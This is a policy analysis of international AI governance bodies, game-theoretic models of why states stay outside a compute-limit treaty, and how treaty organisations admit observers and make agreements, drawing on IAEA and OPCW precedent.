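Several governments have begun to ratify or accept the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* quotes a Chinese spokesman as saying that China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement in November 2026 and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (18 November 2026).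 It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date of the agreement in one place and of the Russian decree in another. The date more likely refers to the decree, because the government had published the decree about a week earlier.

The organisation held its first summit in Beijing in November, where an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and is giving 30 countries a weather-warning system. These benefits are modest, but a state gives up almost nothing by joining.

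Joining WAICO may also put at risk a state's place in Pax Silica, a rival group led by the United States that aims to protect AI and chip supply chains against China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then became a founding member of WAICO. The WAICO agreement allows this, but Sytnik reports that the United States has drafted a warning that states in both groups could lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning was still a draft as of September. If the United States adopts it, Pax Silica members will have to consider that risk when deciding whether to join WAICO.

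### The OECD, the G7 and the testing institutes

The other multilateral arrangements rest on political promises. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are a recommendation with no legal force. Governments outside the OECD may adhere to them, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have done so. At the time of the revision, the principles had 47 adherents, including the European Union. Adherents outside the OECD have no seat on the OECD Council, which decides what the principles say.

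The G7 governments used a similar arrangement for their Hiroshima process. In October 2023 they agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan set up a Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process, and 49 countries and regions took part at the start. Friends can attend meetings and exchange experience, but the G7 writes the texts. Unusually, the code addresses companies directly, so a company can take part even if its government does not. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected voluntary reports on how companies apply the code.

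The network of AI safety and security institutes brings together government bodies that test AI models and compare their methods. It first met in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no founding treaty, so no other country has a right to accede. China is not a member, so the network does not give Chinese and American testers a common technical forum.

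### The dialogue between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it includes a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* takes the announcement as a sign that both countries want guardrails on their technological rivalry.

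It is a channel between two governments with no founding treaty, so a third state has nothing to join. The same two governments would run the MIRI draft's Executive Council. If their talks ever produced a compute limit, every other state would at first be outside the agreement.

It is unclear what the two sides have discussed since. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that in November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, shortly before President Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Washington has little reason to accept, because it would be joining an organisation with two-thirds voting in which China's partners already have the majority.

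### No compute limits, and the price of breadth

The European Union's declaration under the Council of Europe convention is the closest any of these bodies comes to a compute limit. It relies on the AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the Convention does not require anyone to adopt that threshold, and even in Europe the threshold does not forbid larger training runs. The Convention also excludes national defence and, in most cases, research and development, and parties need not apply it when protecting national security. A government could therefore train an enormous model in a military laboratory without breaching it. Each party decides whether to ban particular uses of AI.

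WAICO may even work against a compute treaty. Its members want more computing power, and President Xi criticised American restrictions on chip exports when he presented the organisation. Under the MIRI draft, China would have to help deny chips to states that stayed out of the treaty. Some of those states could be WAICO members that had joined hoping for better access to computing power. China could offer them supervised access instead, but it would have to justify the restrictions to them.

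Duties are weak in both large and small groups, so broad membership does not seem to be the cause. The UN includes nearly every state, and its AI bodies prescribe nothing. WAICO is open to all states and has no compulsory way to settle a dispute. Among the small groups, the G7 has seven member countries and a voluntary code, the network began with ten members and has no binding rules, and the dialogue has two participants and no published limits. Governments seem reluctant to bind themselves on AI whatever the size of the group.

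The Council of Europe convention is the only case in which negotiators clearly gave up part of a binding duty so that particular states would stay in. The known concessions are the weaker clause on companies and some of the exemptions for security and defence, which European governments probably wanted as well. These concessions matter, but one case is weak evidence that treaties in general must choose between many members and strong duties.

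The table shows the position in late 2026, except that the membership figures for the OECD, the Friends Group and the network date from 2024 and 2025.

| Body | Who may join | Who decides | What an outsider may do | Status | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Council members, the EU and non-members that helped draft it; others by unanimous invitation after entry into force | Conference of the Parties reviews and recommends; Committee of Ministers approves amendments | Speak at hearings; seek an invitation later | 21 signatories, 1 ratification, not in force | None |
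| UN scientific panel | Individual experts | General Assembly appoints; experts write the reports | Use the reports | Members appointed February 2026 | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Governments discuss; no binding decisions | Companies and civil society may attend | Meetings set for 2026 and 2027 | None |
| WAICO | Any state | Council, by consensus or two-thirds | States and intergovernmental bodies may become observers; companies may donate | 38 signatories; first summit held; entry into force unclear | None |
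| OECD AI Principles | OECD members; other governments may adhere | OECD Council | Adhere without a seat on the Council | 47 adherents in 2024; not binding | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 only; supporters may enter the Friends Group | G7 governments | Attend as a friend; companies may report | 49 friends at the 2024 launch; voluntary | None |
| Network of AI institutes | No right of accession | Its members | Use published results | 10 founding members; renamed 2025 | None |
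| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Both, by agreement | Nothing formal | Announced September 2026 | None |

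## Why states stay outside a compute limit

A government may stay out of a compute limit even if it thinks the limit is a good idea. It becomes safer when other states restrict their developers, whether or not it restricts its own, so it can leave the restrictions to them. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it mostly in environmental treaties. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), by the economist Scott Barrett, sets out a standard model.

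### Why the coalition stops at four

Suppose ten states can train very large models. A state that limits its own training gives up benefits worth 10 and gives every state, itself included, extra safety worth 3. If it limits alone, it loses 7 overall. If all ten limit, each gives up 10 and receives 30, a gain of 20. But whatever the other nine do, each state is better off by 7 if it doesn't limit, so without a treaty none of them does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had cooperated.

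A treaty helps because its members decide together. If two members limit compute, each loses 4, and if three do, each loses 1, so groups of two or three would not agree to limit. Four members gain 2 each, and none of them has a reason to leave. If one left, the other three would stop limiting because they would lose by continuing, and the state that left would drop from 2 to 0. In Barrett's model, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. Here the ratio is 10/3, so the stable coalition has four members.

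A fifth state would gain 12 by staying outside but only 5 by joining (15 in safety minus the 10 it gives up), so it stays out, as do the remaining five. The coalition of four therefore meets both conditions that *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives for a lasting treaty: internal stability, meaning that no member gains by leaving, and external stability, meaning that no outsider gains by joining. The ten states together gain 80, instead of the 200 they could have had. Each outsider gains six times as much as each member, so every state would prefer to be outside as long as four others are inside.

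Barrett finds that treaties attract the most members when they achieve the least. If limiting compute cost each state 28 instead of 10, no state would gain unless all ten joined. All ten would then stay, because one departure would end the treaty, but each would gain only 2. He concludes that about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

In the model all states are identical, which is far from true of AI. Suppose that two of the ten are much more important, and that each gives every state 6 by limiting. Those two could form a stable coalition, because each would gain 12 and lose 10. The MIRI draft, which starts with the United States and China, rests on roughly this assumption. A smaller state would still do better outside the coalition, where it would get 12, than inside, where it would get 5.

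Evidence for the model is mixed. A laboratory experiment that closely followed one version's assumptions gave very limited support to its predictions. The history of climate policy fits the model better. The economist William Nordhaus writes in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the Kyoto Protocol, as first designed, would have covered 63 percent of the world's 1990 emissions. By 2012 it covered barely a fifth of current emissions, because the United States had withdrawn, no middle-income or developing country had taken on a limit, and emissions had grown faster in countries without one.

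### Penalties and the tipping point

The fifth state is 7 better off outside, so a penalty of 7 would make it indifferent and a higher one would bring it in. The same penalty works on every later state, because each new member adds 3 to a state's payoff whether it is inside or outside. The members could instead offer a reward of 7, but they would have to pay for it.

Nordhaus proposes a penalty of this kind for climate change. Members of his "climate club" would each keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide, for example $25 per ton, and put a uniform tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from non-members. His calculations suggest that fairly low tariffs would get many countries to join if the carbon price stayed below $50 per ton. The tariff also benefits the countries that impose it, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides. This may not be true for AI, because a member that refuses to sell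 chips to an outsider loses the sale.

A penalty usually grows with the coalition, because each new member closes one more market. Let each member impose a penalty of 1 on every outsider. A state deciding whether to join then faces these payoffs:

| States already in | Payoff if it joins | Payoff outside, no penalty | Payoff outside, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | 18 | 12 |
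| 7 | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| 8 | 17 | 24 | 16 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 | 18 |

The tipping point is seven members. With fewer, the next state prefers to stay out. With exactly seven it is indifferent, and with more it prefers to join, so the coalition grows until all ten states are in. A coalition of seven is unstable because each member has only six partners, and so gets 11 inside but would get 12 outside. One may therefore leave before an eighth state joins. The same penalty can leave the treaty with four members or ten, depending on whether enough states expect the others to join.

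Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find the same two outcomes in some versions of a related model, except that the low-membership outcome has no members. They also doubt Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders have agreed not to retaliate. A state has little reason to keep such a promise once others put tariffs on its goods.

If every outsider retaliates with a penalty of 1 on every member, the tipping point among ten states rises from seven to eight. Retaliation hurts early members most. In a coalition of four, each member gains 2 from the treaty but loses 6 to the outsiders' penalties, so it ends up 4 worse off than with no treaty. Founders who expect retaliation would do better to wait for more members before they penalise anyone.

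Barrett and Dannenberg ran a laboratory game in which groups voted on whether to make trade depend on contributions to a common good. When one vote was enough to impose the link, groups tried it more often but were less likely to get everyone to contribute than when it took a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups also did better overall under the majority rule. Governments may behave differently from laboratory players, but the result supports having a treaty take effect only once enough states have joined to pass the tipping point.

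### What an outsider gains because others have stopped

In Barrett's model, an outsider gets the same safety as everyone else and avoids the cost of joining. A state outside a compute limit may also gain from the members' restraint. When the leading developers stop, it can sell to their customers and hire their researchers, and if it keeps going long enough it may take the lead. Suppose these advantages are worth 6. The fifth state now gets 18 outside and 5 inside, so the penalty must be 13 instead of 7. At 1 per member, that would take thirteen members, but there are only ten states. The members would have to double the penalty to 2 per member to bring the tipping point back to seven.

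The extra gain from staying out may also grow as more states join, since each new member is one less competitor. If it grows by 1.5 per member, it is 6 with four members, as before. A penalty that grows by only 1 per member is then always smaller than the gain, and each state that joins makes staying out more attractive to the rest.

Leakage adds to the problem. In climate policy, it means that factories and their emissions move to countries without limits. Under a compute limit, developers could move large training runs to data centres in non-party states. If this cancelled a third of the benefit of each member's restraint, that benefit would fall from 3 to 2 for every state. Six states would then have to join, instead of four, before the members gained anything.

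However, an outsider that depends on copying the leaders has less and less to copy once they stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances at speed *a* through its own research and also closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month by absorbing what the leader has found. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *δG/a*)/*δ* months. The follower gains less from copying as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than its original lag suggests.

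In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from copying. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months and then has nothing left to copy. At the same capability, its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. On these figures, a state outside the treaty would find it much easier to overtake the members than to move far beyond them.

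The lag and the 12 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan inferred the share of copying from them, so the figures are not evidence that real followers are this slow. The mechanism is still plausible, and suggests that the extra gain depends heavily on who the outsider is. A country whose companies mostly adapt other people's open models would gain less from a halt than one with strong laboratories of its own.

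### When one outsider can undo everyone's safety

Many supporters of an AI treaty do not share the assumption made so far, that each state that limits compute makes the world a little safer. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, a single reckless project outside the treaty could undo what all its members achieved through caution and sacrifice. On that view, limits in nine states would achieve nothing if a tenth state carried on.

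Keep the ten states and the cost of 10, but let safety be worth 30 to each state only if all ten limit, and nothing otherwise. If all of them join, each gains 20, as before. A state now faces these payoffs:

| Its choice | All nine others limit | At least one other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 20 | −10 |
| Does not limit | 0 | 0 |

When every state has joined, none wants to leave, because it would lose its own safety and its payoff would fall from 20 to 0. No state then has a reason to free-ride, so no penalty is needed. But it is also stable for every state to stay out, since a state that joined alone would lose 10 and gain nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Every state prefers that all of them limit compute, and will limit its own if it is confident enough that the others will too.

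With these payoffs, a state should join if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that all the others will. If only one other state matters, that is a modest requirement. If nine others matter and each decides independently, a state needs to be about 89 percent sure that each one will join, because at 85 percent the chance that all nine will join is only 23 percent. This is a strong reason to reduce the number of states that could build a dangerous system. The coalition's control of chips can help do this even if it doesn't persuade any state to join.

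A compute limit that every state has joined can still collapse if one government believes it can win the race to superintelligence. Suppose staying is worth 20 to that government. It thinks that if it goes on alone, it has a 50 percent chance of building a superintelligence it can control, which is worth 60, and otherwise gets 0. Leaving is then worth 30, so it leaves, and the others stop limiting compute when they find out. Leaving is the better choice whenever the government puts its chance of success above one in three. If it also counts a failed attempt as a loss of 60, that threshold rises to two in three, but a government that is confident it can control the system may still leave.

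Uncertainty about where the danger begins also weakens the incentive to join. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes climate experiments in which players had to pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a disaster threshold. The results suggest that uncertainty about the threshold may have to fall to somewhere between 30 and 10 percent of its value before groups cooperate reliably. Estimates for AI are much less precise, so a government can tell itself that one more training run will probably be safe.

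### Which beliefs lead to which game

States may disagree about a compute limit because they think they are playing different games. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control would have to be before pausing served a state's own interest. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control and both states suffer. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the loss against it.

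The paper's formulas give two thresholds for the case where the two states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability matter a great deal. Both states race if they put the harm from losing control at less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If they put it above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the thresholds they are in an assurance game, so both pausing and both racing are stable. If second place is worth 0.3 times a safe win instead of nothing, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If a government puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent instead of 15, its lower threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

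A state that is behind is harder to persuade. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. It then pauses whenever the laggard does, however small the loss, and it pauses even if the laggard races when the loss is above 1.4. The laggard prefers to race until the loss reaches about 3.6, because racing is its best chance to overtake. This is a problem for a compute limit, because many of the states it needs are behind.

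Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more realistic. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the new government institutes that test AI. This evidence is weaker than the model. Voters' concern is not a measure of how a government weighs losing control against beating its rival. President Trump also revoked one of their examples, the Biden administration's executive order, in January 2025. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also assumes that a state that pauses can still win, without any risk. States would find a ban that might last for decades harder to accept than such a pause.

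*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous disaster does not slow the race. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to wait. The two models seem to differ over whether a state's own restraint makes the disaster less likely. A government that expects a 20 percent risk whether it or its rival builds the system gains no safety by holding back, but if its restraint would cut the risk to 10 percent, a larger disaster gives it more reason to hold back.

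Critics of a moratorium usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and cited Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, may bring smaller rewards than its supporters think, and makes rivals more likely to race. The effect on rivals matters most for a treaty, because a state that races to be safe from its rivals may be creating the danger it fears, though only if those rivals would otherwise have held back.

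The following table matches these beliefs to the choices they support:

| What a government believes | Game | Likely choice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state's restraint makes everyone a little safer | Free-riding | Stay out once enough others have joined | A penalty or reward larger than the gain from staying out |
| Any one developer could cause a catastrophe, and nobody could control the system | Assurance | Join if all who matter join | Evidence that the others are complying |
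| It can win the race and control the result | Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Losing access to chips, or losing confidence in control |
| The risk is the same whoever builds the system | Preemption | Race, however bad the disaster | Evidence that its own restraint lowers the risk |
| A catastrophe is likely and far worse than losing the race | No dilemma | Stop, even alone | Nothing needed |
| Dangerous AI is impossible or very distant | No shared problem | Stay out | Payment or pressure unrelated to AI risk |

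These beliefs call for different policies. Evidence of how hard AI is to control could move a government from the third row to the second, where it would join if others did. The same evidence would do little to sway a government in the first row, which already accepts the danger but expects others to deal with it. Tariff threats would also achieve little with a government in the second row, which wants to join but fears that others won't.

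Even governments that both prefer a pause need to be able to catch each other cheating. Gan calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating. In an illustrative example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds. At the start, a country has 12 months to respond to the other's secret programme. Inspections with about a 32 percent chance of exposing the programme in that time are enough to make cheating worse on average than pausing, although most attempts would still succeed.

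But Gan assumes that the two countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster each month. After about 19 months, deterring it costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan chose the monitoring cost and payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. Outsiders can expect members to want to spend less on verification just as they need more of it. The model also leaves out third countries, which in reality would not have to admit inspectors.

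### The harms MIRI expects from non-parties

The MIRI Technical Governance Team has published a list of the problems outsiders cause. The most serious is that a non-party builds a superintelligence. Some of the others could weaken the treaty even if no outsider tries to.

**Monitoring costs.** Members have to watch every non-party that might become dangerous. The burden is heaviest at first, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the cost, and small countries may not want to take it on. In the ten-state example, suppose watching the outsiders costs 12 in total. With four members, each pays 3, which turns its gain of 2 into a loss of 1, so the treaty now needs five members to be worthwhile.

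MIRI replies that the United States and China would pay for most of the early work and that richer members would help poorer ones. This is reasonable because both countries would watch each other's AI programmes anyway, and only outsiders with large clusters need close attention. But expense is not the only concern. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security. Smaller members may worry about this more than about money.

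A member could secretly work with laboratories in a non-party state, and even the suspicion of this might damage trust among members. The draft forbids parties and their people to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Inspectors would interview researchers and be stationed in selected organisations, and whistleblowers could get protection and asylum. These rules should work fairly well against companies with offices and bank accounts in member states. They are much weaker against a government that runs the foreign laboratory itself, because it can also order its own inspectors to ignore the work. Such a laboratory would still need chips, and a large cluster is easier to find than a small research team.

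Few people know how to advance the most capable models, so a non-party could gain a lot by hiring even a handful of them. MIRI proposes discouraging these researchers from travelling to such states, threatening them with arrest if they continue dangerous work there, and paying for jobs in safer research. The jobs look the most promising, since they also raise the salary a foreign programme would have to offer. The threat of arrest only works on someone who expects to come back or to visit a member state, and it might also persuade some researchers to leave before the treaty takes effect.

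Companies outside the treaty don't pay to comply with its safety rules, so they can charge less than companies inside it. Firms in states that are considering joining would therefore lobby against it, as would outside firms that hope for large profits from more powerful AI but would not have to pay for a catastrophe. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-parties. This would protect a member firm's sales in member states, but elsewhere the firm would still compete with cheaper products. The problem shrinks as more states join, so it is worst at the start, when the founders most need support from their own industries.

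**Algorithmic progress.** Non-parties may find ways to train the same model with fewer or better chips, which would make smaller clusters dangerous. MIRI thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. How many depends on how much research slows down once the leading states stop. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, an outsider with 1,000 chips would need three and a half years to match the largest model of 2025. At a 1.5-fold yearly improvement, its fastest route would be to wait about four and a half years for better algorithms and then train for two and a half, about seven years in total.

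The draft addresses this mainly by letting its technical body tighten the limits quickly, but tighter limits bind only members, who must give up more while the outsider's research continues unaffected. Of the problems on MIRI's list, this may be the hardest to solve by controlling chips, because the outsider may already own all the chips it needs.

A state may try to build superintelligence if it thinks it can succeed before anyone stops it. MIRI expects other countries to sabotage the project, but if they have chips of their own and doubt that sabotage will work, they may abandon the treaty and race as well. The assurance game then shifts from the outcome where every state is in the treaty to the one where every state is out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the decision to defect as depending on how much defecting first raises a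 state's chance of winning and how much safety the state gives up by leaving. Members could limit the first defector's advantage by detecting the attempt early and being able to restart their own programmes quickly, though a fast restart would also make it easier for any of them to defect.

MIRI's overall reply is that a coalition with the chips, the factories and the cloud services can make a dash "a visible, difficult, losing bet". Scher and colleagues also expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states once they understand the risks better. They may be right about governments that see an assurance game. But a government that understands the risks and sees a chance to free-ride would still stay out, and one that thinks it can control the technology may speed up if it expects a halt.

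## Admitting observers and making agreements with other organisations

A government that would join a compute limit if it trusted the other members needs some way to see what they are doing. One way is to attend their meetings as an observer, which usually means it may speak but not vote. The body that runs the treaty may also want to deal with outsiders, for example to warn the UN Security Council about a secret data centre, ask a non-party for electricity records or borrow another organisation's experts. Somebody needs the authority to do these things on the treaty's behalf.

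### Why the power should be in the text

Under Article 6 of the 1986 Vienna Convention, an international organisation's own rules determine which treaties it can make. Those rules need not be explicit. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even where the Charter does not list them. The Court applied this idea more cautiously in 1996, when it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. It held that the WHO's job was to deal with the health effects of such weapons, not their legality.

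A treaty body with no express power to make agreements could still claim an implied one, and it might well be right. But any member that disliked a particular agreement could dispute the claim, and a new body would have no past practice to cite. An outsider about to hand over sensitive records would also want to know that the person signing could keep the promises in the agreement. A sentence in the treaty granting the power would avoid most of these problems.

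### Who signs and who approves

Article XVI of the IAEA's statute allows the Board of Governors, which runs the agency between meetings of the full membership, to make agreements with the United Nations and other organisations whose work is related to the agency's. The General Conference, where every member has a seat, must approve each agreement or send it back with recommendations, according to the IAEA. A simple majority is enough in both bodies, so no single state can block an agreement.

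*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a similar power to the 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty. The Council may conclude agreements "with States and international organizations" if the Conference of all the parties approves them first. The Council needs 28 votes, two-thirds of its members. The Conference first seeks consensus. If it can't reach one, the chairman delays the vote for 24 hours while delegates keep trying, and then two-thirds of those voting can decide.

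The OPCW's power to make agreements is wider than the IAEA's under Article XVI because it mentions states, but it is less clear how far it covers states outside the treaty. The clause granting the power refers to "States", while the next two clauses of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the one on arrangements for inspections, refer to "States Parties". This suggests that the drafters chose the broader word on purpose. But in 2000 the OPCW cited the broader clause for an agreement on its legal immunities with Britain, which is a party, so "States" may have been meant only to cover routine business of that kind. An agreement to inspect a non-party would still have to rest on this clause, and a member that opposed the inspection could argue that the clause does not authorise it. A compute treaty should use the term "non-party" if the power is meant to cover states outside the treaty.

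### What the agreements with the United Nations do

A relationship agreement sets out how two organisations work together. Under its agreement with the United Nations (1957), the IAEA's most important duty is to report any non-compliance with its safeguards to the Security Council and the General Assembly. It must also give the Council whatever information and help the Council requests for keeping the peace.

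This reporting has had uneven results. In 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December. In 2011 the Board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council did nothing. Reporting a state does not guarantee that the Council will act, because any permanent member can veto action.

The agreement also lets the UN Secretary-General attend the IAEA's General Conference and Board without a vote, and lets the head of the IAEA attend meetings of the General Assembly. Each organisation can propose items for the other's agenda. The IAEA must consider UN resolutions about its work and tell the UN before it makes a formal agreement with another intergovernmental organisation. Under a compute treaty with the same agenda rule, countries that had not joined could ask the UN to raise a complaint about access to chips with the treaty body.

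The OPCW's agreement, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001), follows the same pattern. The Executive Council brings grave and urgent cases directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Unlike the IAEA's agreement, it also requires the OPCW to work closely with the Secretary-General on alleged uses of chemical weapons involving a non-party and, if he asks, to put its resources at his disposal.

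That clause describes what happened in Syria in 2013. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW had no right to inspect there. But the Secretary-General had his own authority to investigate alleged chemical attacks, and Syria had agreed to admit his team, which included OPCW experts. The team confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. Syria joined the Convention that September, under the threat of American air strikes. In January 2014 it exchanged letters with the OPCW and the United Nations on shipping its chemical agents out of the country. According to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), the Council was still receiving reports in March 2026, when it heard that an OPCW team had visited a Syrian scrap yard and seen what may have been pieces of gas cylinders.

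A compute treaty could copy the clause, but would benefit less from it. The Secretary-General has a standing mandate to investigate chemical and biological attacks, but not training runs. The General Assembly or the Security Council would have to create the authority to investigate training runs before the treaty body could lend experts to such an investigation.

### Confidential information and the time it takes

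Both agreements protect confidential information, with an exception. The IAEA need not give the UN information if doing so would betray the confidence of whoever supplied it, but this protection is subject to its duty to help the Security Council, so it cannot refuse a Council request simply because a member supplied the information in private. The OPCW's exception also covers requests from the General Assembly, but it is probably weaker in practice, because the OPCW has to supply information only "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", and the Convention has its own strict confidentiality rules.

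The IAEA reached its agreement with the United Nations much faster than the OPCW did. A United Nations document shows that negotiators approved the IAEA's draft text on 24 June 1957, about a month before the agency legally existed. The final agreement followed in October. The General Assembly asked for talks with the OPCW in May 1997 and did not approve the resulting agreement until September 2001.

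The OPCW shortened the wait by applying the agreement provisionally. Its Conference had endorsed a draft in 1999, and the Executive Council then authorised the Director-General to sign before the final approvals, as the OPCW recorded in its decision of 2001. The agreement applied from its signature in October 2000, eleven months before the General Assembly approved it. Even so, more than three years had passed since the first request. The MIRI draft gives parties 120 days to gather their chips, so the treaty's founders would do better to follow the IAEA and prepare the text in advance.

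### How observers get in

Treaties differ a good deal in how easily they admit observers. The UN climate convention has one of the most open systems. Non-party states that belong to the UN may attend its conferences without asking for admission, as may the UN's own agencies. Other organisations go through the following steps:

1. The organisation applies to the convention's secretariat and shows that it is qualified in a subject the convention covers.
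2. The secretariat checks the application, and a small committee of government representatives reviews it.
3. The conference admits the organisation unless at least one third of the parties present object.
4. The organisation nominates people for each later conference, within a quota. They can attend open meetings and speak when the chair allows it, but they cannot vote.

If 150 parties are present, 50 must object to keep an applicant out. This protects unpopular organisations from a few hostile governments, and the conference has admitted more than 3,000 non-governmental organisations. But when only two or three parties are present, one objection is at least a third, so each party has a veto. If a compute treaty began with the United States and China, this rule would not make it more open to observers until at least a fourth party had joined.

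The OPCW is more selective. Its founding treaty has no rule on observers and lets the Conference adopt its own procedures. Under those procedures, a state that has signed but not ratified may attend after giving notice, while a state that never signed may attend only if the Conference approves its application. Non-governmental organisations need the Conference's approval for the session they want to attend.

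The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes furthest in admitting states as observers. Article 8 requires the organisers to invite non-party states to its meetings, so no member can keep one out. Observer states must pay a share of the costs. At the first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, 34 states attended as observers, including Germany, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, all members of NATO, which relies on American nuclear weapons.

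### What observers gain, and whether they join

An observer learns what the members are worried about, meets their officials and can argue for its own position, and sometimes it can change the rules. The United States has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but in the late 1990s it took part in talks on a protocol to the convention covering genetically modified organisms. With five other exporting countries, it pressed for lighter rules on bulk crops such as maize and soya. The final text includes those lighter rules, though the United States did not join the protocol either. A state with large AI companies could likewise argue for a higher limit in a compute treaty without intending to accept that limit itself.

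Some states that observe a treaty's meetings later join it, and others do not. China and France attended the 1990 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as observers and joined the treaty in 1992. Indonesia observed meetings of the nuclear ban treaty and ratified it in 2024. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and has observed its conferences for many years, but has not ratified it. Germany told the nuclear ban treaty's Vienna meeting that it could not join because membership would conflict with its role in NATO. Germany and Norway observed again in 2023 but did not attend in 2025.

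These cases are weak evidence that observing makes a state join. Governments already thinking about joining have more reason to attend, and China and France had other reasons to join in 1992, including the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Germany's case suggests that observing has little effect when a state has a firm strategic reason to stay out.

Observer status ought to help in an assurance game, because watching members discuss inspection results could convince a hesitant government that they are complying. It would not stop free-riding, but it would not make free-riding much more attractive as long as only parties had access to chips, the main benefit of membership.

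### What the MIRI draft allows

Three provisions in the draft by Scher and colleagues are relevant to outsiders. Article III lets the Executive Council hold sessions with "selected additional Parties", who can join the debate and see sensitive information, but non-parties cannot attend under this provision. Article X lets the Council ask non-parties for information when it is considering an inspection. Non-parties have no duty to answer, and the draft does not say what the Council can offer in return. Article XIV requires a review conference every three years and an invitation to all parties, but it neither invites nor excludes observers.

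None of the fifteen articles gives the Coalition Technical Body the power to make agreements with outsiders or admit observers. The Executive Council has no express power to do so either. However, the Council "determines overall policy" and may delegate authority to the technical body, and a lawyer could try to argue that those words imply such a power. The United States and China could also sign agreements with an outsider in their own right, but these would not bind the technical body or the other parties.

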